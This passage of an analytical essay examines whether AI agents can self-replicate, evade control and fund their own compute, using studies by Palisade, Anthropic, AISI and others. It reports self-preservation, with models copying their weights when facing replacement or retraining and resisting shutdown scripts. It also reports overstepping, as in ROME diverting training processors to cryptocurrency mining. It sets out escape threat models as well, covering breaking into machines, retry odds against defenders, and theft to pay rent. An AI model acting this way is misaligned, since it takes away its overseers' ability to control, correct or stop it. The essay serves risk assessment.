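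Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those models will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and that replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. Such replicators would be slow, perhaps taking days to double in number. Centrum.cz reports that a smaller model takes 28 to 51 hours to prepare a device to run it, and a larger one takes 71 to 150 hours.

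Anthropic's results support only the claim that capable agents no longer have much trouble installing a model on an unfamiliar machine. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* points out that Anthropic did not claim to have shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade had tested replication combined with a break-in five months earlier. An agent on one machine had to break into a second machine, take control of it, transfer a model and a harness, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new model answered a request. The target ran a web application with a single security flaw of a common type, and every model in the main comparison attacked the same application.

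Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so Palisade gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to copy.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
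| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude results are the most informative because the task and the harness stayed the same while the model changed. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. Each model had few runs, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The statistical method Palisade uses gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

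Palisade also stresses that Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, did as well as GPT-5.4. I would emphasize this comparison less, because the interval for Qwen3.6-27B is wide, at about 22% to 47%, and the two models did somewhat different tasks. Palisade used a single agent for Claude and GPT but split the work between two agents for the Qwen models, so that neither agent would run out of context. Qwen3.6-27B also had a smaller set of weights to transfer.

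Opus 4.6's success rate applies only to the first copy. It installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in 19% of its own runs, so a chain started by Opus 4.6 would have to continue with a much weaker agent. By METR's 2023 definition, what Opus 4.6 did would not count as self-replication. The result is better evidence of how well an open-weight model might do if it became as capable as Opus 4.6, which is why Palisade included it.

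Palisade did test whether copies could continue replicating. It restarted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from machines that earlier agents had set up and gave it new targets with different flaws. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. In a variant where the agents had to launch their successors themselves, two of 32 runs produced a working copy.

The most complete demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine and did not intervene until the last copy was working, when it stopped the experiment. The model and its copies broke into the other three machines one after another, through a different flaw each time, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the original prompt to the next. This shows that an unbroken chain of copies is possible, but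 one chain isn't enough to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed.

The designers gave the agent a lot of help. They told it to break in and replicate, and they named the target. Every target machine had the specialised processors and disk space that the model needed. The applications had no defences, and each one stored the login details for its own machine, which Palisade concedes is rare in practice. The agent also had access to the weights from the start, so these tests did not measure whether it could steal weights from a company that guards them.

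The agents still had to identify the flaw, work out how to use it, and choose how to transfer and set up the model. In a minority of successful runs, the agent noticed that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, but it was limited improvisation, since the agent could see immediately whether the alternative worked.

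### A worm that finds its own targets

Palisade's agents had the name of their target machine. A worm, a program that spreads between computers without human input, also has to find its targets. Researchers at the University of Toronto studied an AI-driven worm in June 2026. Centrum.cz describes an academic study from that month in which the worm worked out its approach to each machine as it went, instead of relying on methods prepared for one family of devices. The researchers kept the worm in an isolated network and withheld some operational details because of the risk of misuse.

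Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which agents searched their network, broke into a machine and copied model weights to it across a cluster of specialised processors. Unlike Palisade's test, this work included the search for targets. But the other machines in such a cluster can run the agent's model, while Palisade notes that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors.

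Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who leads innovation at HIM Business School, countered more dramatic interpretations of Palisade's result by describing it as "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. That description is fair, but the planner makes a practical difference. Mirai, a worm that took over large numbers of household devices in 2016, tried default passwords and could reach only the devices its creators had prepared it for. An agent that can find a different way into each machine does not have that limit, although it needs much more computing power to run.

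### Do agents try to replicate on their own?

The agents in these replication tests were following instructions, so their success rates measure only ability. The refusals in Palisade's tests give slight evidence about inclination, but they followed no steady pattern. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second, and 78% of the time on the third. Refusals also depended on how the prompt described the purpose of the task. A copy that refuses could break a chain of replication, but this is not a reliable safeguard, especially with open-weight models, because whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away.

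Other researchers have tested more directly whether models will try to replicate, and Palisade summarises several of their results. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate.

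Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The difference suggests that the attempts depended heavily on what the model had learned about its situation.

AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations, even as the ability it measured rose. This fits the other findings, since the researchers who saw attempts had created circumstances meant to provoke them. But AISI had argued in its RepliBench announcement that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motivation, may be keeping models from escaping, because independence from human oversight would help with many different goals. If that is right, the absence of attempts so far is weak reassurance about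 more capable models. The evidence can't settle the matter, because testers can try only some of the situations an agent might meet.

An agent's own inclination to spread matters much less if a person wants it to spread. Palisade points out that every Qwen model that completed its tests is publicly available. Renting the hardware for Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour. Someone who wrote a prompt like Palisade's would supply the goal, and the agent's success would then depend only on its ability and its targets' defences.

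### Were the test environments too soft?

The most obvious criticism of Palisade's tests is that the targets were too easy to break into, and Palisade's own list of limitations largely supports this. The applications had no firewalls, intrusion detection, or limits on how often the agent could send requests. In a real network, an attacker who got into a web application would usually need further steps to reach the machine running it.

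Palisade argues that its main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that agents are separately getting better at breaking into systems. It cites work by the security company AISLE, which found that small open-weight models with a good harness could match leading models on some offensive tasks. Palisade also did not train any model for replication or tune the harness to the open-weight models, so a determined person might achieve higher replication rates. The researchers consider the trajectory more important than the current limitations, according to Live Science. Zhou and Freeman similarly left out a realistic break-in because earlier work had already tested small models on that step, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*.

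Studying one difficulty at a time is reasonable, but a defended network would have made the copying harder as well as the break-in, and Palisade considers the copying its main contribution. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, and Palisade acknowledges that a security team could detect large transfers and unusual processor activity. It responds that such activity is routine at organisations that work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically need days to detect an intruder. That may well be true, but Palisade didn't test it.

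The objection is weaker against Anthropic's scenario. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews. Centrum.cz reports that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of open connection that Anthropic used, so a trivial break-in is fairly realistic for these devices. The agent is unrealistic, however, because no such device could run GLM-5.2.

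The target machines in Palisade's tests could run a capable model, but machines that powerful are much rarer on the internet than weaker ones, and their owners have more reason to protect them. The machines that are easiest to take over are mostly too weak to run the models that can do it. Palisade thinks that finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

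Smaller models with the same abilities would shrink this obstacle, so Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models matters more than GLM-5.2's success in four of five trials. Palisade's results give the forecast some support. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter line, broke in and copied itself in a third of the runs it did not refuse. The small models in Anthropic's tests could not finish the sequence. But the tasks differed. Qwen3.6-27B had a named target and a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, about 20 times as much as the best of Anthropic's television boxes had.

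## How do success rates on single steps combine?

An agent can be good at every step of a task and still usually fail at the whole. To copy itself to a machine that it first has to break into, an agent must complete each step in order. Its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones:

P(finish) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

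The vertical bar means "given". Nine steps at 90% each, for example, give a 39% chance of finishing.

Scores from component tests can't simply replace the terms in this product. Multiplying them may overestimate the overall success rate, because mistakes carry over from step to step in a full run. It may also underestimate the rate if the same runs tend to go well throughout. For example, two steps that each succeed in 50% of runs have a combined success rate of 25% if they are independent, but 50% if exactly the same runs pass both. An end-to-end test avoids the problem by measuring each step among the runs that reach it.

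### Where Palisade's agents failed

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* records how far each run got in its test of breaking into a machine and installing a working model there. The table shows how many runs, excluding refusals, reached each point.

| Point reached | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 47 | 48 | 36 | 37 | 36 |
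| Found the web application | 45 | 48 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Got login details | 34 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Logged in | 31 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Gained full control | 30 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Launched a second agent | 15 | 27 | – | – | – |
| Found the model files | 12 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 27 | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 9 | 16 | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered a request | 9 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 29 |

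Qwen3.5-122B passed each of the nine steps about 85% of the time on average, but only 9 of its 47 runs (19%) ended with a working copy. Of the 38 failed runs, 17 failed before the agent controlled the target, and six failed while it was finding or copying the weights. The other 15 failed at launching a second agent to do the copying, a step that existed only because Palisade had divided the work between two agents. If every launch had worked, and those 15 runs had then done as well as the others, 18 of the 47 runs (38%) would have succeeded.

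Qwen3.6-27B almost never failed at that step. It lost most of its runs while looking for login details or starting the copied model. The hardest step therefore depends on the agent and its harness as well as the task.

Improving one weak step can greatly raise the overall success rate, as the Claude models show. Opus 4 gained control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 mostly overcame that problem but usually failed at the last step, where only 6 of the 26 models it started answered a request. With Opus 4.6, 29 of 34 did, and the overall success rate rose from 16% to 81%. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on this last step alone, its overall success rate would have been about 60%, compared with only 22% if it had matched Opus 4.6 on all the other steps instead.

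Some of these counts are small, and the rate at a late step depends on which runs get that far. Some failures counted at the last step may also come from earlier mistakes, since a badly configured model may start and then fail to answer. Even so, the overall success rate of 16% does not show that 26 of the 37 Opus 4.5 runs were one step from success.

OpenAI's models improved in the same part of the task. GPT-5 gained control in 45 of 47 runs and copied the weights in 20, but never got the copied model to start. GPT-5.4 started it in 12 runs, and all 12 copies answered. Even the older Claude and GPT models had little trouble breaking into these easy targets. Most of the later improvement came in installing software, where an agent can check its own progress.

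### Ord's half-life for long tasks

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied similar reasoning to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing, called a constant hazard rate, for each minute the task would take a person. Success then falls with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

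P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord explains this pattern by supposing that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that an agent fails the task if it fails any of them. If so, agents seldom recover from their mistakes. His model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

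Because success rates multiply, a small improvement in a reliable agent's rate per step also lets it complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent with a 99% success rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. These figures assume that the rate stays constant and that a single error fails the task.

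They tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number for each, and asking them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. The models didn't need a plan or outside knowledge. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of still being correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers also planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers and confirmed that errors made further errors more likely. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

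METR's data have also complicated the half-life model, since the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than the factor of three that Ord's model predicts. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve that lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the risk rises or falls over time. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant risk, and with a lower κ the risk falls. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

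These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. With a κ of 0.6, an agent has about a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under the half-life model. It does worse than that model predicts on short tasks, so its 99% horizon is shorter than he had thought. How much shorter is very uncertain, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's.

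A falling curve can mislead, however, because it averages over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. Its average success rate drops to 55% at one hour and 25% at four hours, and then takes another four hours to halve. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because the agent fails nearly all the harder tasks and most of its later successes come from the easier ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

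Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves like METR's cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task. Zhao then looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. In METR's data, pairs of successes were often more common than this, which suggests that the risk rises during a task.

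Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in the older of METR's two datasets, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. In the newer dataset, this pattern disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Another possible explanation is that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time it takes people. These results come from one single-author preprint, so whether risk rises or falls within a task remains open.

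Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for agents, so progress from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of curve has also begun to matter more as agents approach the limits of the test suite.

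Palisade's runs suggest that a single half-life is unlikely to describe an escape well, because failures can cluster at one step. Twenty of Opus 4.5's 31 failures came at the last step. An estimate based on the length of the task would have spread the risk over the whole run and given no reason to expect that improving one step could nearly quadruple the success rate.

### Trying again

An escaping agent may get more than one attempt. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that each failure ends the whole effort with chance d. A failure might end the effort because a defender locks the agent out, because the agent runs out of money, or because it breaks something it needed. Otherwise it tries again with the same chances. If E is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then

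E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

since the agent either succeeds at once or fails, survives the failure, and is back where it started. Solving for E gives

E = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table applies this to success rates from Palisade's tests. The values of d are only illustrations, because Palisade's targets had no defences and its researchers could always start another run.

| Success per attempt (p) | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 (no retries) |
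|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Opus 4) | 56% | 24% | 11% | 6% |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B) | 82% | 54% | 32% | 19% |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 91% | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 99% | 96% | 90% | 81% |

If each failure carries a 5% risk, an agent that fails four times out of five will probably succeed eventually. It would make 4.3 attempts on average, which might take only a few hours, since Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make one copy.

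A clear success condition helps here because the agent can tell when it has failed. An agent that wrongly believes its copy is working has no reason to try again. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and similarly noticed that newer agents still struggled without clear feedback, although they were much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them.

Clear conditions for each step help further, because the agent can then repeat only the step that failed. If Qwen3.5-122B could do this at every step, and each failed step had a probability d of ending the effort, its eventual success rate would rise from 82% to 90% when d is 0.05, and from 32% to 40% when d is 0.5.

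Messiness can lower p, the agent's success rate per attempt, but in this model it protects mainly by raising d, the chance that a failure prevents further attempts. For an agent that succeeds on 19% of attempts, raising d from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the eventual success rate from 82% to 32%. If d stayed at 0.05, p would have to fall to about 2% to give the same protection. The features on METR's list that raise d most directly are opponents, irreversible mistakes and resources that run out. An unfamiliar or badly documented system may make each attempt harder, but it doesn't stop the agent from trying again.

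This protection is limited because the chance of eventual success can never fall below p. If p is 19%, d must be at least 0.23 to keep the chance of eventual success below 50%. If p is above 50%, no value of d is enough. Against an agent like Opus 4.6, defenders would have to make the first attempt much harder, for example by removing the kind of flaw that Palisade left in its targets. Well-defended machines would lower p as well as raise d, so Palisade's 81% is not an estimate of p against them.

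### When failures share a cause

The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p and d stay constant, and that neither side learns. METR's data cast doubt on the first assumption. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's success depended only on task length and chance, the agent would have succeeded every time or failed every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%. Agents seem to find some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, even when both take people the same time.

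Retries help much less in that case. An agent with an average success rate of 19% might have a 38% chance against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. With a d of 0.05, its eventual success rate against a randomly chosen target is 46%, compared with 82% for independent attempts. If the agent instead always succeeds against 19% of targets and never against the others, retries add nothing.

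Palisade ran its main comparison against a single target, so differences between targets can't explain the failures there. But the success rate fell when copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked new targets. After gaining control, the model produced a working copy in 9 of 30 runs in the first stage, 10 of 107 in the second and 6 of 90 in the third. Either the new targets or the inherited set-up made the remaining steps harder. A value of p measured in one situation may therefore be a poor estimate for the next.

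An agent can escape some shared causes of failure by moving to another machine, but others will remain. According to Palisade, most failures after the second agent launched happened because an agent ran out of context or a file transfer timed out, not because the model lacked the ability. An agent that repeated the same method would probably run into the same problem again. But a better harness might remove the problem from every attempt at once, so fixing a shared cause can make success rates jump.

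Learning can raise or lower p. Anthropic's test agents became better at installing models when earlier generations left them notes, which suggests that agents can learn from failed attempts. Defenders can learn from them too, and someone who discovers a failed break-in may repair the flaw on every machine in the organisation. This makes the agent's later attempts harder, even on machines it has not yet tried.

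## Can AI agents obtain their own money and computing power?

Every retry takes computing time, and an agent outside its developer's control would have to steal that time or pay for it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the cost of an A100, the processor that ran its 27-billion-parameter model, at $1 to $2 an hour. One copy of that model running around the clock would have to earn only $24 to $48 a day. Qwen3.5-122B needs two faster processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day.

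Ways for an agent to get money differ mainly in how soon it can tell whether an action worked. An attempt to steal cryptocurrency either raises the agent's balance at once or fails. An agent running a shop can check its balance just as easily, but it may need weeks to learn whether a price was sensible.

### Stealing cryptocurrency

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and move it without human approval, so a flaw in the code can let a stranger take the money. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS, tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had stolen from between 2020 and 2025. The models attacked only private simulations and had an hour per contract to write a program that raised their own balance by at least a set amount.

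Together, the ten models robbed 207 of the contracts (51%) within eight attempts each, taking a simulated $550.1 million. Models might have read about the older thefts during training, so the researchers separately examined thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together carried out 56% of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the total is a poor measure of a typical theft.

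A count of successes also does not show large differences in income. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 searched more thoroughly for other places with the same flaw.

The researchers already knew that these contracts had flaws, so the totals don't show whether an agent could make a profit. To find out, they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, enough to rent an A100 GPU for five to nine days.

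The small number of flaws is a bigger problem than the thin margin. The 2,849 contracts came from six months of launches on one blockchain, after the researchers filtered out those with little money or trading. Spread over six months, $3,694 is about $20 a day, less than the rent for one copy even if searching is free. An agent could search more widely, and a better one would presumably find more.

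Better timing could matter even more. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October, but it would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, enough to rent an A100 for 13 to 26 months. An agent that found such a flaw early would have to choose between exploiting it immediately and waiting for the sum to grow, at the risk of someone else taking the money first. That choice lacks the clear success condition that the theft itself has.

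That risk was real, because other people found both flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the first flaw while the researchers were still arranging to do so. A thief took about $1,000 through the second, four days after the agents found it. GPT-5's search would have lost money if a rival had beaten it to either flaw.

On one benchmark, agents were also better at this kind of theft than at finding every flaw in a contract or repairing one. In OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which covers 117 flaws from 40 audits, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining contracts, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI notes that the theft tasks have an explicit objective, so the agent keeps going until the money is gone, whereas an agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after the first.

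An agent can also rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, because the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. A failed attempt there uses only computing time and alerts nobody, so d in the retry formula stays close to zero until the agent acts on the real blockchain.

Even so, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) got much worse results on fresh cases in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested was already finished or about to be released. Five agents each received a copy of the blockchain from just before each theft, and none made a profit on any of the 22. In a separate test, the best agent identified 65% of the flaws. Zhou works for BlockSec, a security company that benefits if human auditors are still needed, but a program scored the agents by checking whether the attacker ended up with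 more money.

This seems hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which Opus 4.5 robbed 13 of 20 recent contracts. The most likely explanation is that the agents in that study had more help. Xiao and colleagues gave them each contract's balances and market information, a tool for planning trades, and a million units of the blockchain's currency to start with. Peng and colleagues left the agents to look up the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens they needed for the attack. An escaped agent would not start with that much money, so its position would be closer to the one in Peng and colleagues' test. However, that test dates from February and March 2026 and can't show what later models could do.

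### Using processors that someone else pays for

An agent that controls somebody else's processors doesn't have to pay for computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the developers of an agent called ROME, describes the agent misusing processors in this way during training. ROME has links to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining (doing calculations that a network rewards with coins). The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, so the developers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code.

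The developers concluded that the agent had diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the agent's tasks. The developers describe both as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning.

The case is weak evidence that ROME was trying to support itself. It rests on the developers' reading of their logs, and they do not report how much the agent mined or whether it could have spent the coins. ROME already had access to the processors, so it misused computing power without having to acquire any. The case does suggest that such misuse takes little skill, because ROME completed only about a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

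Cryptocurrency mining is unlikely to pay for rented processors. If an A100 earned more from mining than it cost to rent, people would rent them for mining until competition removed the profit. Mining makes sense mostly on machines that someone else pays for, and an agent that controls a suitable one could run a copy of itself there instead. In that case, computing power is more useful to steal than money, although the agent loses it as soon as the owner notices and intervenes.

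### Running a business

Honest trade is much messier, as several real shops have shown. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. Its largest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and then selling them for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

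Staff also talked Claudius into discounts and free items. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius announced it would end discount codes but offered them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went considerably better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

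In one message, the chief executive reported revenue of $408.75 for one day, about twice its target. A 12% profit margin on that revenue would have paid for an A100 at the higher price. But the message contains a simple subtraction error, so the revenue figure may not be reliable. People still stocked the shelves and had to approve purchases, and the profits don't account for their wages.

Claudius also remained easy to fool. A staff member convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a human employee had won the job. Both agents were ready to sign an illegal contract for onions until someone told them about the US law against it. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar machine, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's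 AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. It gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent based on Claude, to run a San Francisco shop that rents for $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

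The newest figures come from a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026 under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects this happened because earlier orders no longer fit in the text Mona could process.

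In November the café was still not making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. On those days, Mona could not have supported itself even if the premises, ingredients and staff had been free.

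These trials are an imperfect guide to how an escaped agent would fare, because it would be unlikely to open a café. Rent alone would account for $30,000 of Luna's losses, a cost that an online business would avoid. Anthropic also suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which someone with access to a model's weights could change. The trials are better evidence that agents struggle with customers who exploit them and with decisions whose results arrive late, both of which an online business would also face.

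### Which routes could cover the rent?

The table compares the routes with the $24 to $48 a day that one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model would need.

| Route | When the agent learns whether it worked | Evidence | Could it cover the rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing smart contracts | At once | About $20 a day before search costs in one trial, and occasional flaws worth far more | Not steadily, but one large theft would cover it for years |
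| Using someone else's processors | At once | ROME diverted processors during its training | There is no rent until the owner intervenes |
| Mining on rented processors | Within hours | No direct test, but competition should remove any profit | Probably not |
| Running a shop or café | After weeks | Project Vend improved with human help, and two later businesses lost money | Not on this evidence |

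The models that did best at theft were far more capable than a typical 27-billion-parameter model. A model that small might find fewer flaws, and a larger one would cost more to run.

Income from theft is also very uneven. A theft of $3.5 million, like the one Opus 4.5 carried out in simulation, would pay for a thousand copies for about ten weeks, even at the higher price, but most copies would find nothing before their money ran out. A group of copies could pool its money to survive the long gaps between finds, but if they all search the same contracts, doubling their number won't double the income.

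An agent that steals cryptocurrency still has to turn it into computing power. In AISI's RepliBench, agents could rent machines but failed a simulated identity check, while METR thought such checks would probably slow agents down without stopping them. In the business trials, Mona arranged permits, electricity and accounts with wholesalers, so agents can handle much of the paperwork. But the trials don't settle whether identity checks would stop an escaped agent, which would have no company to name on a form. Andon Labs backed its agents, and in San Francisco it signed the lease and provided a corporate credit card.

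Passing an identity check is a clear task, but the company running the check acts as an opponent. The agent learns at once whether it has passed, and a failure may use up an identity or lead the company to look more closely. The agent can also lose money it has already earned to payment fees and frozen accounts. If it keeps a share s of its income, it must earn 1/s times its rent. An agent that keeps half must earn $48 to $96 a day for each copy.

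An escaped agent would compete with human criminals, who can use the same models to search for the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models. This drop would make the agent's searches cheaper, but it would also make it worthwhile for criminals to search more contracts and search them sooner.

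The agent's main advantage over people is that it needs very little money to keep running. A flaw that yields $30 a day is hardly worth a skilled criminal's time, but it could pay for an A100 at the lower price. That advantage may not last, because a criminal can run an agent at the same cost and keep the profit. A criminal could also partner with the agent, passing the identity checks and renting the processors in return for a share of the takings, so that the agent would need to be good only at the theft.

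## Can an agent keep running while people try to stop it?

People can still switch off an agent that can pay for its own computing power. "Evading shutdown" covers two different tasks. One is to prevent a single stop command that the agent knows about, such as a script that will soon end its program. That takes minutes, and the agent can see whether it worked. The other is to outlast people who are determined to remove it, which has no end point because they can return the next day with a different method.

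The best-known experiments test a single shutdown command. In 2025, Palisade found that some leading models kept working on a list of maths problems after learning that a script would switch them off partway through. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found the effect disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models tested. Palisade concluded that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems. The dispute is about why the models carried on, not whether they could, and the experiments didn't include a defender who tried other ways to stop them.

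### When does a population of copies grow?

A population of copies can survive even if no single copy lasts long. Suppose that each copy makes new working copies at an average rate of a per day, and that defenders remove each copy at an average rate of b per day. The number of copies, N, then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (a − b)N

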